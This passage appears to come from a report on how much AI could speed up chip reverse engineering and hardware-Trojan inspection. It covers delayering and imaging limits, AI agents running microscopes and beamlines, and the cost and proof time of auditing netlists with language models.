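Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the steps that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster those steps become. Suppose a project needs eight weeks for preparation and imaging, then eight weeks for analysis. If AI speeds up only the analysis, *p* is 0.5. Making the analysis ten times faster makes the whole project 1.8 times faster. Even instant analysis would only double the project's speed, because preparation and imaging would still take eight weeks.

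For a large chip, analysis could take a much higher share of the time. Fifty people would need about a year to correct the 6.2 million faults, while imaging a square centimetre with electrons takes about 17 days. Analysis then takes 95 percent of the time, and making it instant would speed up the project about 22-fold. Any further gains would have to come from faster delayering and imaging.

Gehrmann and colleagues estimate that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months, so even the 69 hours of training for their software, SAMSEM, would hardly affect the total effort. Users don't need to repeat the training for each chip, and the trained program runs on consumer hardware.

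The table separates the parts of each step that AI could shorten from those that depend on physics or handling.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What limits the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Delayering | Choosing settings, deciding when to stop | How fast material comes off without damage |
| Electron imaging | Focusing, spotting bad tiles | Dwell time per pixel, number of beams |
| X-ray scanning | Alignment, reconstruction, choosing angles and regions | Photons, detector speed, radiation dose |
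| Recognising wires and gates | Nearly all of it | Computing power |
| Correcting errors | Most of it, if the image shows the answer | Damage that only another sample can resolve |
| Reading the netlist | Most of it | Errors in the netlist, proofs for large circuits |

AI might ease the physical limits by helping engineers design faster detectors or find better etching recipes, but they would still have to build and test the equipment. For example, when trapped charge slowed the milling of the 10 nm chip, DiBattista and colleagues turned to new hardware, an electron flood gun.

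### AI agents at the instruments

Since 2025 several groups have given language models control of microscopes and accelerators. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, connected an agent to the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley. The agent turns a plain-language request into a plan, finds the relevant control channels, writes the scripts and runs the experiment. In a typical task, it cut preparation time about a hundredfold compared with an expert writing the scripts by hand. The experiments were on the accelerator itself, not a sample, and the saving applies only to preparation.

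Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EAA*, tested a similar system at an Argonne beamline with GPT-5, a model that is now more than a year old. They first asked it to focus a zone plate. The agent scanned across a thin line, measured how wide it appeared, moved the zone plate and repeated the scan. It found a good focus after eight positions. Ordinary software calculated how far the image had drifted after each move, because Du and colleagues did not want to rely on the model for something a fixed routine does reliably.

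In another test, the agent had to use a written description to find a star-shaped pattern in a larger sample. Part of the star appeared in its sixth image, and it finished on its eighth. A person could have read the coordinates of the star's centre from the seventh image and moved straight there. Du and colleagues see this as a weakness in quantitative vision, though newer models may already do better. They also limit how far the agent can move the motors and let users require approval for each action, since a wrong command could damage the instrument.

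*TEM Agent* (Wall, Pattison and colleagues, 2025) similarly connected a commercial language model to a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin sample. The model set up and completed complicated workflows without extra training.

*AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated scanning electron microscope for samples that nobody has studied before. A person loads the samples, switches on the beam, marks each sample's position and sets the number of images. The system then aligns and focuses the microscope and chooses where to zoom in, and the person unloads the samples at the end. An image-recognition model divides each picture into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The program first zooms in on the patches whose descriptions differ most from one another. It then favours places where patches that looked alike at low magnification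 differed at high magnification.

This is an efficient way to survey an unknown material, but it could miss a Trojan, because an altered cell may look ordinary at low magnification and the program avoids taking many pictures of areas that look the same. An inspector would need to choose regions by comparing them with the design, or image everything. Imaging everything would lose the time saved by choosing where to look, and the agent's main benefit would then be that the microscope can run overnight without an operator.

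Agents could help more with setting up each sample, which Nikitin and colleagues aligned by hand. If alignment took ten minutes and the scan took one, instant alignment would cut the session from eleven minutes to one. Saving ten minutes would hardly matter for a scan lasting 16 days.

### Reading the netlist at scale

Reading a clean netlist is already quick for small circuits. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 25 minutes to audit a circuit of about 2,000 cells from its netlist and 37 minutes from its layout file. Agent crashes, overloaded services and test environment failures spoiled 27 percent of all runs in the study. An inspector would have to repeat such runs, adding time and cost.

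The results of Efe and colleagues give a rough estimate of the cost for a whole chip. Their largest case, the 20,794-gate part of an Intel 80386, cost about 0.12 cents per gate. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre and four transistors per gate, a square centimetre contains 2.5 billion gates, which would cost about $3 million at the same cost per gate. This extrapolates a very long way, from a circuit about 120,000 times smaller, which the method recovered in only one of two runs.

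Proof time may be a harder limit than price, because the last proofs cover the whole netlist at once. Together, the two final proofs of a run took a median of 2 seconds and a maximum of 251. Efe and colleagues allow 600 seconds for each proof and acknowledge that such proofs limit the size of circuit they can handle. An inspector would have to divide a large chip into blocks, prove each one separately, and check the connections between them.

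Much of an accelerator consists of memory and identical arithmetic units, and this repetition would reduce the work considerably. An agent could interpret one copy of each repeated block, and ordinary matching software could compare the rest with it. The software would still have to check every copy, because an attacker might have altered only one.
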